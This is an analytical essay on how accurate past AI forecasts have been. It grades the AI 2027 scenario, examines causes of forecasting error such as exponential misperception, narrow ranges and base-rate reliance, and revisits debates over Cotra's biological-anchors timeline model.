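Measuring AI's present effect has become harder still. Someone might use AI to spend ten minutes building an interactive chart that would have taken a day by hand, but they would never have spent a day on it. The time saved is large but the extra value may be small, so METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about value instead of speed. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes another approach, in which everyone does the same task. Participants using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others did in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. This 1.8-fold speed-up is relative to using an earlier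 AI model, not to working without AI.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is unusually easy to check because it contains many numbers and dates. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's first months with what had happened.

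Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated a "pace of progress" multiplier for each prediction, which is the actual speed of change divided by the speed in the scenario. If a measure doubles in six months in the scenario but takes twelve in reality, its multiplier is 0.5. They combined the multipliers by category and got an overall pace of about 65% of the scenario's.

If progress continued at 65% of the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, the rest of the scenario would be delayed too. The scenario came out 21 months before January 2027, so the progress it forecast by that date would take about 32 months, until late 2027. Superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029 instead of at the end of 2027. The authors doubted that the pace would stay constant.

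The average hides large differences:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software problems, the scenario had AI scoring 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- In the scenario a leading company was worth $500 billion by June 2025, while OpenAI reached that value in October.
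- METR's time horizon for coding grew at 1.04 times the pace of the authors' model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. The mean of all the individual predictions gives 75% instead of 65%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider this a worse measure. In July 2026 they added a note that, with more data, the pace looked more like 75%. A month later Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave a range of 70–90%. By then they had dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the increase doesn't come only from faster progress.

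Revenue is the furthest ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion.

One of the slowest measures, how much AI speeds up AI research, has since moved ahead of the scenario too. The authors had judged this speed-up to be smaller than in the scenario, partly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues concluded that it was five months ahead, based mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders can't fully check that assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledged that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

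*AI 2027* has been somewhat too fast overall, but much closer than most forecasts that expected less progress. It depicted what its authors thought was the most likely course of events, but their median dates were later, so a multiplier a little below 1 is roughly what they should have expected.

### Is the error about capability or use?

Hinton, Brin and Musk made forecasts about jobs and products that were too fast, while most of the forecasts that were too slow were about benchmarks and mathematics. Other scored forecasts, from Taylor, Todd and the grading of *AI 2027*, fit this pattern less well.

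| Forecast | Subject | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | Capability | 74.5% | Too fast |
| 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025 | Capability | 37.2% | Too fast |
| 60% chance that an OpenAI model solves a Millennium problem in 2025 | Capability | Happened in September 2026 | Too fast |
| An AI agent called Manus replaces half of white-collar jobs in six months | Jobs | Did not happen | Too fast |
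| AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | Use | 5.7% | Too slow |
| OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | Use | $100 billion by July | Too slow |

The first three rows show that enthusiasts' forecasts can be too fast about capabilities as well. But the forecast about Millennium problems was off by only nine months, whereas the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 were off by about 28 years.

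The last two rows are exceptions, where the forecasts were too slow. Superforecasters made the revenue forecast, and their error is hard to dismiss as a technicality, because businesses and consumers don't usually keep paying for tools they never use. However, a company can buy AI for all its staff in a week without changing how many people it employs, so revenue can grow long before jobs disappear. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

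The forecasts about capabilities that were too slow came mostly from surveys and panels, while the forecasts about jobs that were too fast came from famous people and social media accounts whose words others remembered. The difference may therefore be due to who made the forecasts rather than what they were forecasting. Panels have done well when forecasting the wider economy. Todd reports that most forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and there have been none.

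A better comparison uses forecasts of the technology and of its social effects by the same person. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* contains both. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, found its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but its predictions about social effects mostly wrong even in direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. One essay can't establish a general rule, but this one suggests that social effects are harder to forecast.

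Forecasters sometimes blur what AI can do with how it affects employment. At the end of 2025, Hinton predicted that in 2026 AI would gain the ability to replace "many, many jobs" (Fortune, 2025). This is a forecast about capability, so full employment wouldn't refute it, but many readers probably took it as a forecast of unemployment.

### How slowly does AI spread?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have the best-known explanation for why social effects lag. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argued that AI would take decades to transform the economy and society. Their later guide describes a long causal chain between a more capable model and any effect on society. Benefits and harms come from deploying AI, not from developing it, and people and institutions can speed up or slow down each step. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would stay true even if AI began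 to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the technology.

Radiology fits their account well, since regulators, insurers and the rest of the job were all obstacles to replacing radiologists with a working model. Software is a harder test because it has few such rules and programmers took up AI quickly. But Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a delay there too. They studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, and compared those that already had the tools with those that didn't yet. The tools made coding more productive, but the firms' software output and employment changed less.

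With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which a colleague checks new code before the firm uses it. Reviews took longer, and more of the code needed revision. Suppose a feature takes six hours to write and four to review. If AI halves the writing time but adds an hour to the review, the total falls from ten hours to eight, a saving of only a fifth.

But there is growing evidence that adoption has sped up. By the end of 2025, workers were using AI for more of their tasks than most forecasters had expected, and the companies' revenue exceeded forecasts in 2026. In July 2026, Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed Americans. One in five said AI now did most or all of a task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. The most common such task was analysing data. Epoch AI notes that taking over a task isn't the same as displacing a worker,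 and a single survey can't show how fast the share is growing.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe their causal chain as a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological. The forecast of decades is a much stronger claim, and it doesn't follow from the chain alone, because a process with many steps can still be fast if each step is fast. Better AI may also shorten some steps. For example, a model that reviewed code reliably would remove the bottleneck that Chen and Stratton found, though it wouldn't change what Medicare pays for.

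## What causes the errors?

Forecasts of AI have been wrong in both directions, so no single cause can explain all the errors. Good experiments support several of the proposed causes, but those experiments mostly tested people on rows of numbers or the spread of a disease. They don't by themselves show that the same mistakes affect forecasts of AI.

### Straight lines and doublings

Something grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every period, and linearly if it gains the same amount. Two readings aren't enough to tell which is happening. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 2% to 4% in six months. The score could be doubling every six months or gaining two points every six months.

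| Months since first score | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains two points each time | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 12% |
| Doubles each time | 2% | 4% | 8% | 16% | 32% | 64% |

The two forecasts are two points apart at 12 months and 52 points apart at 30 months. Someone who assumes the straight line will see little reason to worry about the error until it is very large.

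Todd made this mistake in 2025. He admits he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. He says he had corrected it by the end of that year and that his forecasts have been more accurate since.

Psychologists have studied this error since the 1970s. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to continue exponential series by intuition. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) reports that the participants took account of only a small part of the growth. According to a follow-up, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, people continue a series that multiplies by *e*^*b* each period as if it multiplied by roughly *e*^(*βb*), where *β* is typically below 0.2.

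For a series that doubles each period, a *β* of 0.2 means that people expect it to multiply by only about 1.15 (2^0.2) each period. Over five periods the series grows 32-fold, but they expect it only to double. Showing them more of the series doesn't help, as the follow-up's title says. People forecast falling series much more accurately.

More recent experiments used epidemics. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports an experiment from March 2020 in which participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, as one would expect if they had treated the growth as linear. On average, they underestimated the growth by 46%.

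Education doesn't seem to cure the tendency to underestimate exponential growth. *Intuition and exponential growth* found this bias in highly educated people who knew about it. Changing how the growth is presented helps more. In the same experiment, the median answer was 15,000 cases when a disease was described as growing by 26% a day, and 256,000 when it was described as doubling every three days. The right answer was about a million. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that people also underestimate much less on a logarithmic chart, where each doubling takes up the same height.

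In a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes, Claude Shannon wrote that people extrapolate "along a straight line" while science and technology tend to grow exponentially, so their predictions are usually "far too conservative". He added that people predict faster trains and overlook the possibility of aeroplanes.

The opposite mistake is to assume that exponential growth will continue. The score in the table can't double again, because it would reach 128%. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons and concluded that growth had already passed its steepest point. The paper was meant to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, not to offer its own. A few months later, METR's longest time horizon at 80% success doubled, which counts against the paper's curve. Its general warning still holds, as the American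 energy forecast of 1972 shows.

Todd's admission is the clearest evidence that straight-line thinking affects AI forecasts, but it comes from one person. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests that many people made the same mistake when language models' scores on one benchmark rose only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, leading them to expect years of waiting. That is plausible, but it is an inference about their reasoning. The experiments also apply poorly to surveys about human-level AI, because survey respondents don't have a series of numbers to extend.

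### Expecting the old trend to return

Superforecasters rely heavily on *base rates*, the frequencies of similar events in the past. Dramatic changes are rare, so this usually works well. But when progress speeds up, the same habit can lead them to expect the slower trend to return.

Todd also admits that in early 2025, when it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, he often chose a forecast halfway between the new trend and the old one. Suppose a measure of AI used to double every eight months but has recently doubled every four. Over a year, it would grow by a factor of 2.8 on the old trend and 8 on the new one. A forecaster who assumes a doubling every six months expects a factor of 4, which is half the right answer if the new trend continues and about 40% too high if the old one returns. This is a sensible hedge when there is little evidence, but it becomes a bias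 if the forecaster keeps doing it after the new trend has lasted for years.

The superforecasters' spending estimates also fit this explanation. According to a commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, an online discussion from December 2025, they predicted in 2022 that the most expensive *training run* (the computation that produces an AI model) would cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Those figures imply growth of about 20% a year until 2030 and less than 6% a year afterwards, which would be normal for a mature industry. A report written for Open Philanthropy in 2020 had predicted billion-dollar runs by 2025.

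Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that superforecasters had confused the usually good rule "nothing ever happens" with the claim that AGI in particular never happens. This is a guess about their reasoning, and it can't be the whole explanation, because the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected too much of climate technology. Steinhardt, who ran the 2021 contest on AI benchmarks, suggested that his forecasters may not have tried hard enough.

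### The planning fallacy

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, which psychologists call the *planning fallacy*. Armstrong and Sotala, citing Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), write that managers often estimate a project's length quite well if they aren't directly involved in it.

If the planning fallacy affects AI forecasts, we would expect the people building AI to underestimate how long it will take, and some have. The proposal for the Dartmouth workshop predicted significant progress in one summer, and Roger Schank did not keep his ten-year promise in time. AGI researchers have also given earlier dates than other AI researchers, though the planning fallacy is only one possible reason.

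Other builders were too pessimistic about their own projects. Wilbur Wright thought flight was decades away while he was working on it, and the OpenAI team that set an AI system to work on the Millennium problems didn't expect it to solve any. The planning fallacy also can't explain the errors of most survey respondents and superforecasters, because they aren't forecasting their own projects.

The planning fallacy is well established for everyday projects, but its role in AI forecasts is only an inference. A proper test would compare developers' forecasts for their own systems with outsiders' forecasts for the same systems. METR's 2025 trial came closest, and the developers doing the work expected AI to save less time than the outside experts did. But these forecasts were about the effect of a tool, not when a project would finish.

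### Ranges that are too narrow

Late in 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For one question, readers predicted what share of the human participants in a programming contest the best AI would beat. They had to give a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer. Carlini (2025) found that at most half of these ranges can be right, whatever the answer turns out to be.

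He could tell this without waiting for the result because the ranges disagreed so much. Suppose five people answer "40% to 70%" and five answer "80% to 99%". No result falls in both ranges, so at least five people must be wrong. If all ten were well calibrated, about nine should be right on a typical question. Everyone was free to give a wider range, even "0% to 100%".

Carlini saw the same overconfidence across the quiz. Some people were 90% sure that the most valuable AI laboratories would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. OpenAI reached the top of that range in October 2025, more than a year before the earliest date in the quiz. Another reader gave a much wider range, from $2 billion to $20 trillion. People who thought the cost of training a model could reach tens of billions of dollars gave wider ranges than those who were sure it would stay below $1 billion.

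Narrow ranges cause people to be surprised more often, but don't bias their forecasts toward faster or slower progress. Carlini found overconfidence both among readers who expected AGI and mass unemployment and among those who thought AI was a fad. His respondents were volunteers who read his website, so they may not represent AI researchers or professional forecasters. But his findings are direct evidence from AI forecasts, and they don't depend on how AI turns out.

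### Too little feedback

Experts develop good judgement in some kinds of work but not in others. Armstrong and Sotala drew on psychological research to list ten conditions that distinguish the two kinds of work. The table shows seven of them and how forecasting human-level AI compares on each.

| Experts do well when | Experts do badly when | Forecasts of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| They get feedback | They get none | None until it arrives |
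| The task repeats | The task is unique | Unique |
| The problem is fairly predictable | It is less predictable | Less predictable |
| They can analyse it objectively | They have only subjective judgement | Mostly subjective |
| They can break it into parts | They can't | Possible, but many don't |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors | People expect errors |
| They judge things | They judge behaviour | Unclear |

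Feedback is among the most important of these conditions, and it works best when it is immediate. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who forecasts human-level AI may have to wait decades. Missing feedback leaves forecasters' biases uncorrected, though it doesn't by itself make forecasts too early or too late.

Benchmark forecasters usually learn the results within a year or two. If a lack of feedback causes some of the errors, their forecasts should improve with practice, and some have. Steinhardt wrote that progress on the MATH benchmark surprised almost everyone, but that the better forecasters "adjusted quickly after the first surprise" and were mostly well calibrated afterwards. Todd reports a similar improvement in his own forecasts.

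Forecasters as a group have learned less. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that they underestimated progress again in Steinhardt's follow-up contest, and the experts on the LEAP panel still greatly underestimated progress on FrontierMath in 2025. Experience doesn't always provide feedback. The programmers in METR's trial used AI for months and still believed it had made them faster, perhaps because they never saw how long the same task would have taken without it.

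### Effort or insight?

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind", which is progress through hard work and money, and "insight", which requires new and unexpected ideas. People are fairly good at predicting grind. For example, video game companies often announce release dates that are too early, but the dates are rarely absurd. Growth in computing power is even more predictable, because it averages the efforts of many engineers.

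Insight is much harder to predict. Armstrong and Sotala's main example in 2012 was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. Its age suggested that a proof wasn't close, but nobody had a good way to estimate when one would come, and mathematicians seldom tried. Armstrong and Sotala thought AI might be even harder to forecast, because nobody knew which insights it still needed, whereas mathematicians at least knew what they had to prove.

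Forecasters who think a problem needs only steady work, when it also needs new insights, will predict a solution too early. The early researchers who hoped to build up a simple program bit by bit made this mistake. Armstrong and Sotala think many people also made it when they predicted AI for the year computers would match the brain's processing power, without showing that AI required nothing else. McCarthy was more careful in 1977, when he said the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that the Einsteins had to come first.

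Overestimating the gap between two abilities makes forecasts too slow. Todd says his forecast for the Millennium problems was so low partly because he expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. One of Carlini's respondents likewise wrote that language models were "not great at novel reasoning".

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written. A group of independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes how Alpöge guided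 the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

The proof therefore took insight from a person and a machine, and an enormous amount of grind. Armstrong and Sotala were right that its date was very hard to predict, but their distinction between insight and grind looks less clear than it did in 2012. Companies can now spend money on computing power and get a system that supplies some of the insights. If that continues, forecasts based on effort may work better than Armstrong and Sotala expected, though AI research may still need ideas that no existing system can provide. Nobody has measured how often forecasters confuse insight with grind, and the evidence that they do comes from the reasons a few of them have given for their forecasts.

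### Incentives and social pressure

Researchers who need money have a reason to promise fast progress. Patrick Winston, an AI researcher, said in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, the field had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". The leaders of AI companies have a similar incentive today, although their recent forecasts have overestimated the pace of progress only slightly.

The wish to look respectable can instead push forecasts later. Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that AI had always been "on the border of respectability", and a researcher in such a field risks ridicule by naming an early date. Forecasters may also copy people they respect, which spreads those people's errors. This is called *herding*, and it can make forecasts too early or too late.

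Another reason some people kept short timelines to themselves is that they feared speaking openly would persuade others that AI was important without persuading them that it was dangerous. A commenter in the 2025 discussion remembered a private event in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality for this reason. Such silence makes published forecasts later than informed people's real views, the opposite of the publication bias that AI Impacts described.

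### The charge against Open Philanthropy

Yudkowsky (2025) started that discussion by arguing that Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, had held badly mistaken beliefs about AI before ChatGPT. In his account, they expected AGI in thirty years or more, let that belief control their funding, and promoted it at the expense of better views. He accepted that they were sincere but thought their beliefs were "ultimately self-serving", because they hadn't seen how hard it is to keep the wish to please funders and friends from influencing one's timelines.

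His main example was the 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, using comparisons with the human brain and evolution, and then estimated when someone could afford it. Her median date was 2050. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the median was 2090 in her conservative version and 2040 in her aggressive one.

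The replies disputed several parts of the charge.

- Toby Ord described an exercise from 2017 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where eight people drew their forecasts for AGI without seeing each other's. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, so the middle of the group was 2034.
- Cotra herself moved her median to 2040 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, as Stein-Perlman (2022) reported in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*.
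- Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, said he had given transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036 and had spent much time planning for AI within ten, five or even three years. He now thinks it more likely than not by about 2031, and accepts that his old timelines might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was.
- Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra's definition required AI that could make the world economy grow by 20–30% a year. He still considers a median of about 2050 reasonable for that.

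Other replies addressed social pressure more directly. A researcher whose centre received money from Open Philanthropy recalled that a staff member there had refused to give him an opinion, so that grantees wouldn't adapt their views to the funder's. He agreed that many people deferred to Open Philanthropy, but thought they did so because of its reputation for good thinking. He added that plenty of people defer to Yudkowsky for the same reason.

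Yudkowsky also suspected that superforecasters had told Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear. A commenter objected that the superforecasters expected much slower progress than Open Philanthropy's staff did, so flattery should have led them to predict faster progress. Yudkowsky replied that Open Philanthropy might have signalled that it wanted to hear slower predictions than its own, but he conceded that superforecasters might simply be worse at forecasting AI than he had thought.

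Yudkowsky seems right that Open Philanthropy's best-known estimate, from Cotra's report, was later than many well-informed people privately expected. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than that. But this doesn't show that social pressure caused the gap. Kokotajlo put the numbers he thought most accurate into Cotra's model and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that people choose the numbers to fit their intuitions, while Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Both can happen, and we can't tell which was more common from recollections posted years later.

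### Which causes have the best evidence?

The table ranks the causes by how well the evidence connects them to forecasts of AI, starting with the strongest.

| Cause | Makes forecasts | Evidence in AI forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges that are too narrow | Overconfident in either direction | Carlini's quiz shows it directly |
| Straight-line thinking | Too slow | Todd's admission, backed by many experiments outside AI |
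| Expecting the old trend to return | Too slow when progress speeds up | Todd's admission, and the superforecasters' spending estimates |
| Too little feedback | Wrong in either direction | Some forecasters improved after seeing results |
| Confusing effort with insight | Wrong in either direction | The reasons a few forecasters gave |
| Incentives and social pressure | Wrong in either direction | Recollections, many of them disputed |
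| The planning fallacy | Too fast | Inferred from other kinds of project |

Overly narrow ranges are the best-supported cause, but they can't explain why most recent errors go in the same direction, because they lead to surprises in both directions. Straight-line thinking and expecting the old trend to continue can explain it, so they are the most likely reasons that forecasts in the 2020s underestimated the pace of progress. But the direct evidence for both comes largely from one forecaster's explanation of his own mistakes.

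## How should past errors change a present forecast?

Most forecasters of the 2020s expected AI's abilities to arrive later than they did, while Simon, Good and Minsky had expected them far too early. People draw at least four lessons from this record: ignore forecasters, move their dates earlier, widen their ranges, or trust the outside view. Each would have improved some past forecasts and made others worse. Which one helps depends largely on what caused the error and whether the forecaster has already corrected it.

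### Four lessons from the same record

Ignoring everyone who has been badly wrong would leave few people to listen to. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) attacks other people's forecasts but admits to some bad ones of his own. In 1999 he called 2020 the most realistic date for self-improving AI to surpass humanity, and he once owned a "Singularity 2005" T-shirt. He thinks past failures justify some initial doubt about a new argument of the same kind, but that the argument still deserves a hearing.

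Someone who ignores forecasters and plans their next twenty years as if AI will change little is still forecasting that transformative AI is unlikely. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay by Scott Alexander, calls this the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", in which people notice that a model could be wrong and take that as a reason to believe nothing unusual will happen. But a model can also be wrong because AI arrives sooner than it predicts.

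The second lesson, to move every date earlier because recent forecasts were too slow, would have helped with mathematics but not with radiologists or robotaxis. Participants in the 2022 tournament who underestimated AI also greatly overestimated green hydrogen. Past errors also vary too much in size to show how far to move a date. Researchers' median date for solving a famous open problem was off by 28 years, while AI Digest's respondents missed the 2025 FrontierMath score by less than a percentage point.

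Widening the range has better support, because Carlini's readers gave ranges that were much too narrow. But people often widen a forecast only on the late side. Yudkowsky imagines a critic who tells him to spread his probability over more years, and so move his median later, because he might be wrong. He answers with the extreme case of a forecast whose median is 50,000 years away. That forecast is spread very thinly, but it gives AI only about a 1% chance of arriving in the next thousand years, which few people would call humble.

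A forecast's range can widen without its median moving. Suppose someone gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2032, with most of their probability between 2029 and 2035. They could move 10 percentage points from 2031 to 2027, and another 10 from 2033 to the 2050s. The range would be much wider, but the median would still be 2032.

The outside view depends on which past cases a forecaster chooses. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match the brain's processing power. He was nearly right about the computers, which reached his figure in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow. A reader who knew this in 2020 would have wanted to move the next brain-based forecast later, or earlier if they thought instead of flight and fission, which both arrived sooner than some experts expected.

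### What a run of surprises can show

Suppose a reader thinks a group's forecasts are equally likely to be biased toward slow progress or to be unbiased. Suppose also that results exceed the group's median forecast 80% of the time if the forecasts are biased and 50% of the time if they are not. Each result above the median then multiplies the odds that the forecasts are biased by 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6.

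After one such result, the odds are 1.6 to 1, a probability of about 62%. After four independent results, the odds are 1.6⁴, or about 6.6 to 1, a probability of about 87%. But if one new training method raised all four scores, the four results count as one, and the probability is still about 62%.

| Independent results above the median | Chance that the group leans slow | Chance that the next result beats its median |
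|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 65% |
| 1 | 62% | 68% |
| 2 | 72% | 72% |
| 4 | 87% | 76% |

If the misses since 2021 amount to two large surprises, the third row is closest to the real situation. The last column matters most to someone using the group's next forecast, and it changes slowly as surprises accumulate. Even after four independent surprises, about one result in four should still fall below the median.

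In this example, a result below the median shifts the odds more than a result above it. One result below the median multiplies the odds by 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4, which almost exactly cancels two results above it. A reader who remembers only the results above the median will therefore become far too sure that the forecasts are biased.

The 80% is invented. The calculation treats a result just above the median the same as one far outside the forecaster's range, although the second is much stronger evidence. It also leaves out the possibility that the group tends to predict progress that is too fast, and it assumes that the group's forecasting habits stay the same.

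### When a correction overshoots

The direction of AI forecasters' errors has changed at least once. Suppose a reader had learned from 1960s forecasts, which predicted progress too soon, to double every predicted wait. In 2022, researchers expected five milestones to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT reached all five within months. Doubling those forecasts to between eight and twenty years would have roughly doubled an already large error.

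Forecasters also learn from their own mistakes, as Jacob Steinhardt did after the surprises of 2021. A reader who raised Steinhardt's next forecasts by much to correct for those misses would have made them less accurate.

But a forecaster's own correction can be too small. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon AI would reach on software tasks by the end of the year, at a 50% success rate. The best model's time horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 by the end of the year. She forecast 24 hours, above the trend, because progress might have sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated that a new model had reached about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she raised her guess to over 100 hours.

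METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, so Cotra didn't rely on the exact figure. She also looked at the 19 tasks in the test that would take a person more than eight hours, 14 of which the new model had solved at least some of the time. A reader in January could have known that Cotra had already adjusted her forecast upwards, but not that she should have adjusted it further.

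### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's best-known forecast shows why it helps to find the cause of an error. In her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, she estimated when transformative AI would arrive by taking the gap between the computation used to train the best AI of the time and the computation transformative AI would need, then dividing it by the growth rate of *effective compute*. Effective compute combines how much computation developers can afford with how efficiently their algorithms use it.

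Cotra used budgets, chip prices and past improvements in algorithms to estimate how fast the effective computing power available for AI would grow. Nobody knew how much computation transformative AI would require, so she made several guesses from biology, called "anchors", and took a weighted average. One anchor was all the computation that animal brains had performed during evolution. Others started from the human brain and assumed that AI would have to learn tasks lasting seconds, hours or years. Her report gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

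Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was unsound. In his view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need given that knowledge. Only the available computing power has a reliable graph, and Moravec got the date wrong even though he had forecast that correctly.

Yudkowsky also argued that brains and computers may use computation as differently as they use energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year in which computers could first draw 20 watts. He expected researchers to find a route to AGI that needed less computation than the one Cotra had used for her estimate. He was also suspicious that her median was thirty years away, because a saying known as Platt's law holds that AI forecasts always put their target at that distance. He joked that her estimate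 of algorithmic progress was the sort of number that could be adjusted to produce such a result.

In reply to this criticism, Yudkowsky has an imaginary opponent point out that if the biological estimates contain almost no information, they can't also show that the true date is earlier than 2050. He concedes this, saying that the method reveals very little about the date and that he has other reasons to believe Cotra's date was too late.

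### The input that did the damage

Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so nobody can check the date Cotra forecast for it yet, but Alexander could check how fast she expected effective compute to grow. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published an extended version of her model in 2023, had expected 3.6-fold growth a year. Later figures from Epoch AI put actual growth at 10.7-fold a year.

Most of the difference came from algorithms. Cotra and Davidson expected algorithmic efficiency to grow 1.3-fold a year, but it grew about 3-fold. They were closer on computing power, which they expected to grow roughly 2.8-fold a year and which actually grew 3.6-fold.

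A simple calculation shows how much each error matters. Alexander describes the gap as about twelve orders of magnitude, or twelve successive multiplications by ten. At a constant rate of growth:

Years needed = 12 ÷ log₁₀(growth per year)

| Inputs | Growth per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| As Cotra and Davidson expected | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Only computing power corrected | 4.7-fold | 18 |
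| Only algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

The real models are more complicated, so their dates differ from these. But in this version, correcting the algorithms alone removes nine of the ten excess years.

Cotra had based her estimate mainly on one study of image recognition. It found that between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match an early neural network called AlexNet halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of roughly 70% a year. She lowered this to about 30%, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a narrow test but cannot yet test improvements on a transformative AI.

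Her reasoning was plausible, but the study was a poor guide. Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, which left little to improve, while work at the frontier still offered large gains. Even the unadjusted 70% was far below the actual 200%.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input, algorithmic progress, than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed this out in a critique, mainly to support a different objection. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than the model assumed. He also criticised the model for using single values where it should have used ranges, which made its result too confident.

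Hobbhahn's criticism suggests a better way to widen a forecast, which is to vary one input that there is a specific reason to doubt. If Cotra had allowed algorithms to improve by 30%, 70% or 200% a year, the simple formula would have given 22, 18 or 13 years, which widens the range on the early side.

### One miss, three explanations

Alexander thinks the method held up well, because the model would have been impressively accurate with one or two better numbers. He reports that Davidson's version gives AGI in 2030 with Epoch AI's figures. *Takeoff speeds update* also put newer figures from Epoch AI into Davidson's model, but the new growth rates moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 only to late 2034. To reach about 2030, it also had to raise the estimate of how much AI research existing systems could already do. The 2030 date is itself a forecast, and Alexander's main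 evidence for it is that it matches current opinion.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* draws the opposite conclusion, that the method was broken. Averaging several estimates reduces error only if each comes from a sound process. Tiny worms called nematodes performed over 90% of the computation in the evolutionary anchor, which the essay takes as a sign that the process had lost touch with reality. Alexander had argued that removing the extreme anchors barely changes the result because they cancel out. The essay compares this to an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth, with a range that allows for the return of Christ at one end and gifts from aliens at the other. Few people would trust the 2.5% figure just because those extremes cancel.

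The two essays also disagree about whether AI has changed in the way Yudkowsky predicted. Since 2024, developers have improved models by letting them compute for longer while answering. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* counts this as the kind of shift that Yudkowsky said would upset Cotra's calculations, while Alexander considers it too small to qualify.

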